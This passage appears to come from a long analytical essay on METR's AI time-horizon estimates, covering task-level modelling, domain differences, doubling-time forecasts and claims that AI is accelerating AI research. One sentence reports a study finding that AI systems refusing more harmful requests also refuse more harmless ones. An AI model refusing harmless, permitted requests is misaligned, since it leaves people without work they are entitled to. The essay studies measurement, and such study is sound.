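Ududec then tried a different success curve, which treats a task as a chain of $n$ steps that the agent has to do well enough. If $\pi_k$ is the chance of doing step $k$ well enough after managing all the earlier ones, the chance of success is

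$$p = \prod_{k=1}^{n}\pi_k = \exp\left(-\sum_{k=1}^{n} s_k\right), \qquad s_k = -\ln \pi_k.$$

The quantity $s_k$ is the surprisal of step $k$. It is zero for a step that the agent is certain to get right and grows as the step becomes riskier. Ududec assumed that the total surprisal grows roughly as a power of the task's length and also depends on the agent and the task. Without the noise term, this gives

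$$\ln(-\ln p_{ij}) = \alpha \ln t_i + u_i - v_j,$$

where $u_i$ is the effect of the task and $v_j$ that of the agent. It is the Weibull curve from the previous section with a task effect added.

The blocks between agents disappeared with this curve, which has no separate abilities for different kinds of task, so such abilities weren't needed to explain them. Differences in difficulty that task length doesn't capture could have produced the blocks. Suppose an eight-hour task is only as hard as a typical one-hour task. Agents with horizons of a few hours will do much better on it than METR's fit predicts, while weak agents will fail it as expected. Agents of similar strength then have large residuals on the same tasks. Ududec changed the shape of the curve and added task effects at the same time, so it isn't clear which change removed the blocks. The task effects are the more likely cause,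 because Barry found that a Weibull curve alone predicted unseen results about as well as METR's.

The blocks between tasks remained, and Ududec does not know why. Task families are an obvious possible cause. If some agents are better at crosswords than their ability predicts and others are worse, all the crosswords will have similar residuals, and giving each crossword its own difficulty cannot remove the pattern. The second model from Nguyen and Fithian would not remove it either, because its family term makes a family harder or easier for all agents alike, and its beta distribution draws an independent deviation for every pair of agent and task.

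METR's bootstrap resamples whole families, so it accounts for blocks within a family but not for blocks that cover many families, such as all the optimisation tasks.

### The public tasks

Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon falls by 40% without METR's public tasks, may be a real example of such a block. When METR compared Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 on the public tasks where the older agent had room to improve, nearly all of the difference came from four machine learning problems in RE-Bench:

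| RE-Bench task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Train a small chatbot | 0% | 100% |
| Solve programming contests in Rust | 25% | 100% |
| Predict the best settings for a large training run | 25% | 86% |
| Repair a damaged language model | 50% | 100% |

On average, success on these tasks rose from 25% to 97%, more than a single ability score would predict. With a slope between 0.6 and 1, the gain of just over one doubling in the 50% horizon would raise a 25% success rate only to between 40% and 50%.

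The comparison somewhat exaggerates the jump because it leaves out tasks that Opus 4.5 already passed every time. With only four tasks, the jump could also be due to luck. But METR notes that Opus 4.6 did particularly well on similar optimisation problems in Anthropic's own tests, which makes luck less likely.

These tasks can move the horizon by hours because RE-Bench supplies five of the suite's 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The choice of task set could also reverse a ranking, as it did for Agents C and D. An agent with a nine-hour horizon on both the full suite and the private tasks would rank below Opus 4.6 on the full suite and above it on the private tasks.

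Agents sometimes perform similarly on public and private tasks. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) ranked 25 entries on its public tasks and on a held-out set. The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.87, so about 93% of pairs of entries were in the same order in both. However, tasks written for the same benchmark probably need much the same skills, so this tests whether rankings hold on new tasks more than on new kinds of task.

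### Horizons in other domains

In its July 2025 comparison of nine benchmarks, METR found that horizons differ widely between domains. Software, mathematics contests and science questions all had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen or a web browser. Difficulty controlling the mouse may explain part of this gap, since one of these computer-use benchmarks had inaccurate clicks in 75% of the failures its designers examined.

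A single ability scale can still describe the results despite the 40- to 100-fold gap (5.3 to 6.6 doublings), if computer-use tasks are harder by the same amount for every agent than other tasks of the same length. Each domain then needs its own conversion from human time to difficulty. The similar growth rates METR found are consistent with this. A second ability would be needed only if the order of the agents, or the distances between them, changed from one domain to another. But even if one scale works, a horizon from software tasks can't be used as a horizon for office work.

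In some domains, human time, or the closest proxy for it, barely predicts success. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If the typical lengths in these groups were 1 and 45 minutes, the slope is about 0.14 per doubling of length. METR extrapolated that the model's success rate would fall to 50% only beyond 1,000 minutes, far outside the data. METR had decided not to rely on a benchmark's horizons if more than half of the agents had slopes below 0.25, and it left the video results out of its main analysis.

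Video length is a poor measure of how long a person needs to answer a question about the video, since they can skip to the relevant part. METR also tried a benchmark that records how much of each video a viewer needs to watch to answer. GPT-4o-mini's success rate fell by only 0.9 percentage points per doubling of that length, and the 95% interval included zero. In freelance programming, the price of a job did not predict o1's success either. AISI warns that human time is an inexact guide even for its own security tasks, because AI struggles with some tasks that take people little time and easily completes others that people find hard.

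The largest study outside software is *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, by Matthias Mertens and colleagues at MIT. Experienced workers rated more than 60,000 responses from 41 AI systems to about 12,000 text-based tasks from their own kinds of work. A response counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits. The log-odds of success fell by only 0.27 for each tenfold increase in human time, which is 0.08 per doubling. When Mertens and colleagues estimated the slope on METR's data, they got 1.08 per tenfold increase, or 0.33 per doubling. (The figure is lower than the usual 0.6 probably because it pools agents of very different strength.)

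With such a flat curve, a rise in success from 60% to 65% makes every horizon six times as long. This is why Mertens and colleagues found horizons doubling every 2.7 months while success rates rose by only 8 to 10 percentage points a year. They prefer to measure progress by success rates.

Noise in the workers' time estimates could flatten the curve, but it would have to be extreme. Mertens and colleagues calculated that a median error of a factor of 5.5 would be needed to bring METR's slope down to theirs. Barry's figure for the experts' estimates in METR's suite implies a median error of about a factor of 2. Leaving out METR's shortest tasks also explains little of the difference, since the slope is still 0.99 per tenfold increase.

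The slopes differ between occupations. Success fell significantly as tasks got longer in 11 of 22 job families, while the slope was statistically indistinguishable from zero in the other 11. Computer and mathematical jobs had a slope of 0.29 per tenfold increase in task length, nearly the same as the overall figure, so subject matter can't be the main reason for the difference from METR. The form of the tasks may matter more, because each task came with all the necessary information and asked for a single answer of up to 700 words. The AI system never had to explore a codebase or recover from its own mistakes.

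Nguyen and Fithian point out that a single difficulty scale could still be useful even if human time is only weakly linked to success. One ability score might predict the workers' ratings well if the difficulties are estimated from the ratings themselves, but the score couldn't be expressed in hours.

### Models with several abilities

Multidimensional item response theory gives each agent several abilities. With two, the log-odds of success are

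$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = a_{i1}\theta_{j1} + a_{i2}\theta_{j2} - d_i.$$

The numbers $a_{i1}$ and $a_{i2}$ are the task's loadings, which *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) describes as weights on the agent's abilities. An optimisation task might have loadings of 1 and 0, and a fault-finding task loadings of 0 and 1. Agents C and D would then have different abilities, and the model would predict their results correctly for any mix of the two kinds of task.

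In this equation, a strong ability makes up for a weak one, which is often unrealistic. Being good at algebra won't help an agent answer a question about a chart it can't read. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) therefore uses a rule that gives most of the weight to the agent's weakest relevant ability. Suppose an agent is 3 units above a task's demand for coding and 1 unit below its demand for vision. Averaging the two gives +1 and a 73% chance of success, while counting only the weaker one gives −1 and a 27% chance. The study also fixes each task's demand for each ability in advance, on a scale from 0 to 5, which leaves fewer numbers to estimate from the results. METR similarly fixes each task's difficulty by the time humans take to complete it.

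The number of abilities a study finds depends on what it measures. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed 134 AI systems on eight safety benchmarks. A one-factor model explained 47% of the variance and fitted poorly, while a three-factor model explained 77% and fitted well. Systems that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a single safety score would mix a strength with a weakness. These benchmarks measure how systems respond to requests rather than whether they can complete long tasks.

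Scores on capability benchmarks correlate much more strongly with one another. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs, with 0.79 for pairs within a category and 0.68 across categories. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, one dimension accounts for most of the variation in scores, and the remainder is called "Claudiness" after Anthropic's Claude. The Epoch Capabilities Index is based on this broad correlation.

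Part of that agreement comes from comparing old systems with new ones. Epoch AI notes that systems released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations. Suppose Agents C and D both improve greatly each year but keep their different strengths. Over five years of releases, their scores on the two kinds of task would be highly correlated, even though this year's C and D would still rank in opposite orders on them. Correlations among agents released at about the same time are therefore more useful for choosing between current agents.

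*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how much such differences matter for rankings. The reliability of a ranking based on one agent benchmark was about 0.44. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks raised it to 0.75. If reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from general ability, and the remaining noise depends only on the number of tasks, one can work out the size of the benchmark-specific differences. Set the variance of general ability to 1, and write $v$ for the variance of agents' strengths on particular benchmarks and $e$ for the remaining noise. Then

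$$\frac{1}{1+v+e} = 0.44 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{1+v/9+e} = 0.75,$$

which gives $v \approx 1.06$ and $e \approx 0.22$. Agents thus differ about as much in their strengths on a particular benchmark as in their general ability. More tasks from the same benchmark reduce $e$ but leave $v$ as it is.

### The case for one score

Within software, one ability score per agent predicts results well. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) fitted Rasch models to four coding benchmarks. It measured accuracy as the chance that a model assigns a higher probability to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would score 0.5. Accuracy was between 0.92 and 0.95 on the data used to fit the models. On SWE-bench Verified, it was still 0.94 for results left out of the fit.

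Ge and colleagues also split each agent's ability into one number for the AI system and one for the software around it, and added the two together. This model scored 0.93 on SWE-bench Verified for combinations that were not in the data used to fit it, compared with 0.85 for using each task's average success rate. Letting some AI systems benefit more than others from good software did not improve the predictions. These scores do not rule out a second ability, because most benchmarks have many tasks that nearly all agents pass or nearly all fail, and a model can rank those correctly without any information about an agent's particular strengths.

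Simple models also do better on METR's own data, where even giving each agent a separate slope made predictions for unseen task families worse. A slope is not a second ability, but the result shows that the data contain little information for estimating extra parameters. Nguyen and Fithian's checks on a time horizon include whether one ability per agent and one difficulty per task are enough, but in their analysis they assume that they are.

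A full second ability, with its loadings, would add 254 parameters to the 482 in the two-parameter model, far more than a slope would add. Each task's difficulty and two loadings would have to be estimated from only 26 agents, many of which always pass or always fail the task. The two abilities would also have no natural meaning, because one can rotate the axes and adjust the loadings without changing any prediction.

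There is a cheaper way to test for a particular strength. An analyst can label one kind of task in advance, such as optimisation, and give each agent a single adjustment for it:

$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = b\,(\theta_j + \delta_j x_i - d_i).$$

Here $x_i$ is 1 for optimisation tasks and 0 for all others, and $\delta_j$ is the agent's extra ability on optimisation tasks. This adds at most 26 parameters, and a penalty can pull the adjustments towards zero unless the data clearly support them. If the adjustments improve predictions for families of optimisation tasks left out of the fit, the analyst should report a separate horizon for that kind of work. The label has to come from the task descriptions, because if the analyst instead picked the tasks on which Opus 4.6 did surprisingly well, it would appear to have extra ability on them even if those results were due to chance.

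## Forecasting from the estimates

To forecast when agents will reach a given horizon, an analyst needs a current horizon and a doubling time. An error in level makes every horizon too long or too short by the same factor, while an error in trend makes the doubling time wrong. A tenfold error in level moves a forecast by only a year or two. An error in trend has little effect on forecasts for nearby targets, but its effect grows with the distance to the target.

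### What a constant factor does to a date

Suppose that the horizon is $h_0$ at date $T_0$ and doubles every $D$ months. It reaches a target $H$ at

$$T^* = T_0 + D\,\log_2\frac{H}{h_0}.$$

If the true horizon is shorter by a factor of $k$, replace $h_0$ with $h_0/k$. The date then moves back by

$$D\,\log_2 k.$$

The delay is the same for a target of one day as for one century, because neither the target nor the current horizon appears in this expression. For example, at a slope of 0.6, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon. With a doubling time of 4.3 months, agents reach 80% success on tasks of a given length 10 months after they reach 50%.

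METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) applied this rule to its own measurements and concluded that, with a doubling time of seven months, a tenfold error would change arrival dates by only about two years. With a doubling time of 4.3 months, the same error would change them by 14 months.

Moss's dispute with METR over 80% horizons is a good test of the rule. For Claude Opus 4.5, Moss's typical horizon was 22 times as long as the marginal one. Since $\log_2 22 \approx 4.5$, the marginal forecast should lag by about 19 months. The mean crossing dates in Moss's updated post, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, are as follows:

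| Trajectory | Target | Typical 80% horizon | Marginal 80% horizon | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | One month | February 2029 | October 2030 | 20 months |
| Linear | 125 years | December 2032 | August 2034 | 20 months |
| Quadratic | One month | February 2028 | January 2029 | 11 months |
| Quadratic | 125 years | February 2030 | December 2030 | 10 months |
| Power-law | One month | April 2028 | June 2029 | 14 months |
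| Power-law | 125 years | September 2030 | September 2031 | 12 months |

In the linear rows, horizons grow exponentially, and the delay is 20 months for both targets, as the rule predicts. In the other rows, growth speeds up, so the doubling time near the crossing date is shorter than 4.3 months and the same factor causes a shorter delay.

According to the post's summary, the effect is at most about a year. This is roughly right for the two accelerating trajectories but not for the linear one. It is also roughly right for a different comparison, between METR's published 80% horizon and Moss's marginal one, which differ by a factor of about 8 for Opus 4.5, equivalent to 13 months.

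All these delay estimates depend on Moss's marginal horizons being correct. With a residual spread of 2.2 doublings, the gap between typical and marginal 80% horizons can be at most 1.9 doublings, so the delay would be at most 8 months.

The definition of a month can matter as much as the choice of horizon. Moss seems to have calculated the dates using all of the roughly 730 hours in a calendar month. A horizon of 730 hours is 8.6 doublings from Opus 4.5's typical 80% horizon of 110 minutes in November 2025. On the linear trajectory, agents would reach it in December 2028, close to the February 2029 in the table. They would reach a working month, which is about 170 hours, about nine months earlier.

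### Four trajectories with the same past

Moss's main question was whether the data show exponential growth or something faster. The post fits the same item response model with four different assumptions about how ability changes with release date:

- A linear trajectory has two parameters. Ability rises by the same amount each month, so horizons double at a constant rate.
- A quadratic trajectory has three parameters and lets ability rise faster and faster.
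- A power-law trajectory also has three. It can bend up or down, and the data favoured an upward bend.
- A saturating trajectory has four. It is an S-curve that levels off at a maximum ability.

Moss compared them using a leave-one-out score, which is the sum of the log scores when each result is predicted from all the others. The four totals differed by at most about six points over thousands of results, and the Brier scores were nearly identical.

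The forecasts are much further apart. These are the mean dates at which the 50% horizon crosses each target, with 95% intervals:

| Trajectory | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power-law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |

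The saturating trajectory almost never reaches either target. The 125-year target comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has used horizons of roughly that length for an AI that could take over coding.

The linear and quadratic trajectories reach the one-month target 10 months apart and the 125-year target 31 months apart. The targets are 10.6 doublings apart. The linear trajectory covers that distance in 46 months, or 4.3 months per doubling, while the quadratic one averages 2.4 months per doubling. For the distant target, the shape of the trend therefore matters more than whether the horizons are typical or marginal.

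The near-equal scores are weaker evidence than they look. Leaving out single results hardly tests a trajectory, because the agent's other results, and those of agents released around the same time, are still in the data and largely determine the prediction. A harder test would be to fit each trajectory to agents released before some date and score its predictions for later agents. The current suite has about three years of data, so even this test might not distinguish a straight line from a gentle curve.

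Kwa noted that METR's data go back to GPT-2 in 2019, and guessed that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. Moss then refitted all four trajectories to the longer record. Their scores were even closer, within about three points, but the older agents introduced a kink that no single smooth curve fit well.

Moss also tried a trajectory that reaches infinity at a finite date. The estimated date hardly moved from the range assumed at the start because the data contained almost no information about it. All the intervals in the table are too narrow because Moss treated the human times as exact.

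### When the factor is not constant

The rule for errors of level works only if the error is the same for every agent and every task length.

The residual spread may change with task length. With a slope of 1 within a task, a spread of 2 doublings makes the marginal 80% horizon 0.9 doublings shorter than the typical one, and a spread of 4 makes it 2.3 doublings shorter. If the spread is 2 doublings for hour-long tasks and 4 for month-long ones, a correction measured on the short tasks is 1.4 doublings too small, and the forecast for the marginal horizon is six months too early. Nguyen and Fithian let the spread vary with human time in their second model, so an analyst can check for such a change within the suite, but the suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours.

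A changing slope has a similar effect on any horizon other than the 50% one. If later agents have a slope of 0.8 instead of 0.6, the gap between their 50% and 80% horizons shrinks from 2.3 to 1.7 doublings. The 80% horizon then reaches a given length two to three months sooner than it would if the gap stayed constant.

An error can also affect the newest agents most. For example, leaving out METR's public tasks shortened the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 much more than those of most other agents. A line from the March 2023 version of GPT-4, whose horizon was 3.5 minutes, to Opus 4.6 in February 2026 gives a doubling time of 4.5 months with the full suite, and 5 months with the shorter horizon for Opus 4.6. Noise in the human times has a similar effect because it inflates the horizons of the strongest agents the most.

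The relation between human time and difficulty is the hardest to check, because it may change beyond the longest measured tasks. Suppose that ability rises steadily and that each doubling of task length has so far required 4.3 months of progress. A calendar month is 4.6 doublings longer than 30 hours, so progress from 30-hour tasks to month-long tasks should take 20 months if the relation holds. It would take 30 months if each doubling above 30 hours added 50% more difficulty than before, and 10 months if each added 50% less.

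There is a reasonable argument for the last case. Cotra observes that people can rarely split a one-hour task such as debugging a failing test, because each step depends on everything before it. But a team can write a design document for a month-long software project and divide the work, and few projects seem to need one person's unbroken attention for a year. If long tasks are mostly bundles of shorter ones, an agent that can reliably do 80 hours of work could make progress on projects of any size.

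Cotra doubts that this will work completely. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might take two months. Reliability is also a problem, because a bundle of ten tasks fails if one fails and nobody notices. But agents are cheap and can keep doing tedious work, so they can do much more planning and documentation than human teams do. One of Cotra's colleagues proposed measuring long tasks by the calendar time a large team would need, so that less of the measured length would come from work that can be done in parallel.

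### How fast horizons have been doubling

When METR moved from its original suite to version 1.1 in January 2026, it published doubling times for both:

| Agents included | Original suite | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The two long-run figures agree partly because both trends start from the same earlier estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR did not rerun on the new suite. Moss's figure of 4.3 months (interval 3.7 to 5.1) is the same as METR's 131 days.

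Changing the task suite shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by 20%, because the new tasks made older agents look weaker and newer ones stronger. The horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while those of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%, so no constant factor can describe the change. METR notes that the new doubling time is within the old interval, but that interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites share most of their tasks.

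The choice of period matters even more. Horizons grow by a factor of 3.6 each year if they double every 196 days, and by a factor of 17 if they double every 89 days. The post *METR Time Horizons* treats the faster growth as real but expects it to slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies devote a sizeable fraction of their computing budgets to reinforcement learning, which trains an AI system by rewarding successful attempts. Companies can quickly multiply the computing they use for reinforcement learning while it is a small part of the budget, but once it is a large part, it can only grow about as fast as the budget does.

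The trend depends on how task length is measured. In 2025, METR found a doubling time of under three months on SWE-bench Verified, using annotators' estimates of working time. If annotators underestimated short tasks more than long ones, the measured doubling time would be shorter, because the same progress would cover more doublings.

In *BRIDGE*, Liu and colleagues found a doubling time of about six months. They took the strongest agent in each two-month release window and converted its estimated ability into a length of task with their fitted line. Write that line as

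$$\log_2 h = A + B\,\theta.$$

If ability rises by $r$ units a month, the doubling time is $1/(Br)$. An error in $B$ therefore changes the trend, while an error in $A$ shifts only its level. A horizon requires regressing difficulty on time rather than time on difficulty. This divides $B$ by the $R^2$ of 0.81 and shortens the doubling time from six months to 4.9. The direction of the regression could therefore explain about two thirds of the difference between the six-month estimate and METR's figure for the period since 2023. The two estimates also use data from different agents and benchmarks.

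The treatment of human times seems to affect the trend much less than it affects the horizons. ErnestScribbler found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, though a systematic error could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. At 4.3 months per doubling, that factor moves a forecast date by about five months. A 10% error in the doubling time moves the date as much only after 12 doublings. The error in the horizons is therefore the larger concern for a target horizon of one month. A target of 125 years is about 17 doublings away, so the error in the doubling time matters more there, moving the date by about seven months.

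That result covers only the ways of handling human times that ErnestScribbler could test on METR's existing tasks. It does not account for a new task suite or establish whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people. Defining the horizon differently can also change the trend greatly. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* measures agents against human reliability, which cuts the doubling time to 1.9 months.

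### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% horizon that any agent would have on METR's software tasks by the end of the year. The best agent at the time, Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours. Cotra raised the median to 24 hours because growth might have sped up, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40.

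By early March, Cotra considered this much too low and guessed over 100 hours instead. Extending METR's three doubling times from Opus 4.5 shows how little the two forecasts need to disagree about the starting point:

| Doubling time | Agents used for the trend | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | Since 2019 | 21 hours |
| 131 days | Since 2023 | 42 hours |
| 89 days | Since 2024 | 114 hours |

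The January forecast is close to the first row, and its 80th percentile is close to the second. The March forecast is close to the third. Choosing among three published trends changes a 13-month forecast by a factor of more than five. The 95% interval for Opus 4.5's horizon spans a factor of about four.

Opus 4.6 changed Cotra's mind. It was released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. Taken literally, that is a doubling time of under two months, but two agents are too few to establish a trend. The wide interval for Opus 4.6 began at about five hours, close to the estimate for Opus 4.5, so the horizon alone did not rule out a tiny improvement. Cotra did not rely on the horizon estimate, and was persuaded more by successes on most of the suite's longest software tasks and by projects outside the suite. Agents had written a C compiler and moved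 a large game to a new platform, work that would take a person weeks or months.

Those projects had unusually precise specifications, and Cotra treated them separately from the forecast for METR's kind of task. Horizons would have to double every 108 days to grow from 12 hours in early February to 100 by the end of December. They would have to double every 87 days if the starting point were Opus 4.6's horizon estimated without the public tasks, which is about seven hours. Both doubling times are close to those METR had measured since 2024, so the revised forecast needed little or no further acceleration.

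Cotra also predicted that METR would struggle to write tasks hard enough to measure such horizons. This proved right by May, when METR added its warning about estimates above 16 hours on the 1.1 suite. Forecasts of 24 hours and 100 hours are both above that level, so results on that suite cannot show which is more accurate.

### The longer tasks of November 2026

METR's update of 20 November 2026, by Kinniment and colleagues, focuses on abilities relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America, which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, some capabilities continued to improve exponentially. The agents were better at coding than at work that requires judgment.

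METR asked agents to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its researchers judged none of the designs useful. In another task, agents graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Such work is hard to check automatically, which makes it hard to train for with reinforcement learning.

To extend the coding forecast to tasks that require judgment, an analyst needs to know how much shorter agents' horizons are on those tasks and whether they grow at the same rate. If they were 30 times shorter and grew at the same rate, judgment would lag by $\log_2 30 \approx 4.9$ doublings, or 21 months at the earlier pace. But estimating that factor requires some successes, and the evaluation-design task provided none. Zero successes put an upper limit on ability but don't show how fast it is growing. There is also no good reason to expect the same growth rate if the recent gains in coding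 came from a training method that works best when a computer can check the answer.

The new tasks also bring back the problem of joining two suites. An analyst who plots old estimates for early agents alongside new estimates for recent ones may mistake the effect of changing the tasks for a change in the rate of progress. To guard against this, the analyst can run several agents, including some of middling ability, on both suites and check that the difference between each agent's two horizons does not depend on its ability.

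In October, Nguyen and Fithian recommended interpreting horizons together with diagnostic plots, especially when a suite grows to include longer tasks. Kinniment and colleagues devote one appendix to diagnostics of the time horizon and another to how they estimated difficulty and timed people. The relevant plot is of difficulty against human time, which Nguyen and Fithian drew for the 1.1 suite. Extending the old trend would be justified if the line stays straight through the new range, but if it bends, every date beyond the bend would need to be recalculated.

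### Equal steps on an ability scale

One way to avoid the shortage of long tasks is to forecast ability instead of time. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI introduced in 2025, treats each benchmark as if it were a single exam question. The expected score of AI system $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}},$$

where $C_m$ is the system's capability, $D_b$ the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ its discrimination. Suppose that one system scores 88% and another 27% on a benchmark with a discrimination of 1. The first is 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty and the second 1 unit below, so they are 3 units apart. If the discrimination were 2, the same scores would put them only 1.5 units apart. Combining about 50 benchmarks and 200 systems allows Epoch AI to compare systems that never took the same test.

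Lewis objects that equal steps on this scale need not be equal gains in capability. Epoch AI assumes a logistic curve for every benchmark, and that curve determines how many units separate a score of 27% from one of 88%. A different curve would keep the systems in the same order but change the distances between them. If three successive systems score 0, 1 and 3 on the index, the second gain is twice the first, which looks like acceleration. On another scale with the same order, they might score 0, 1 and 2, with equal gains.

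Lewis considers the choice of curve a fairly minor problem, since replacing index values with simple ranks hardly changes the results (the two correlate at about 0.97). The larger problem is that the tests change along with the systems. Designers write new benchmarks to separate the current leaders, and from 2024 many of these tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, just as systems trained for reasoning appeared. The index shows faster progress from about the same time. Benchmarks released since then have about 1.5 times the discrimination of earlier ones, which is consistent with the scale itself having shifted towards what the new systems do well.

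Growth in time horizons also sped up in 2024, but Lewis doubts that this is independent confirmation, because agents were then moving from the suite's single-step tasks to its longer ones. If the longer tasks separate agents more sharply, steady progress will look faster after the change. The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes would add to the effect, since agents need little extra ability to cross it.

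The measurement explanation accounts for a one-time jump better than for the pace since. On the 1.1 suite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, has a horizon of 60 minutes, and Opus 4.5, released nine months later, has a horizon of 320 minutes. The horizon therefore doubled every 3.7 months over a range that is entirely above the flat stretch and far from the single-step tasks. Lewis also calls the evidence for the measurement explanation far from conclusive.

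The objection also applies to forecasts. A straight line on one scale is a curve on another, so extending a straight line means choosing a scale. Moss's linear and quadratic trajectories could describe the same history, with the ability scale stretched at the top in one of them. Log human time has at least one advantage over the index. Anyone can check whether a doubling from 10 hours to 20 requires as much progress as a doubling from one hour to two, but the equivalent check for index points requires first deciding what the points measure.

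### Claims that progress has doubled in speed

In November 2026, a claim that AI progress had accelerated relied on such a scale. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) summarises the central finding that capabilities at Anthropic advanced about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the year before, as measured by an internal version of the Epoch index. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times for the speedup, measured against the period from March 2024 to October 2025.

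Such a ratio compares two distances on the index, so it changes if the scale is uneven. If the tests used for recent systems exaggerate gains by half, a measured ratio of 2 is really 1.33. This matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to research, provided that AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra thinks the company has already crossed that threshold.

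Cotra's further inferences magnify any error in the ratio. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more computing power, so doubling its overall rate requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. Better algorithms in turn come from both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these inputs matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or four to nine times. Cotra arrives at about ten times after allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Squaring alone turns a range of 1.3 to 3 into a range of 1.7 to 9.

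The case for acceleration also draws on evidence besides the index. Anthropic's staff informally reported that internal AI systems sped up their work by about 12 times, which is close to Cotra's estimate, though people are poor judges of their own productivity. METR had other evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and METR describes much of that evidence as open to several interpretations. Outsiders therefore have to rely on the index, which is the measure most exposed to Lewis's objection.

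Measuring progress in units of computing power would avoid part of the problem. An analyst could estimate how much more computing power last year's methods would need to match this year's score on a fixed set of tests. This comparison assumes only that equal scores mean equal capability, so equal gaps in score don't have to mean equal gaps in capability. If improvements in methods once halved the required computing power every eight months and now halve it every four, progress in algorithms has doubled in speed on those tests, however scores relate to capability.
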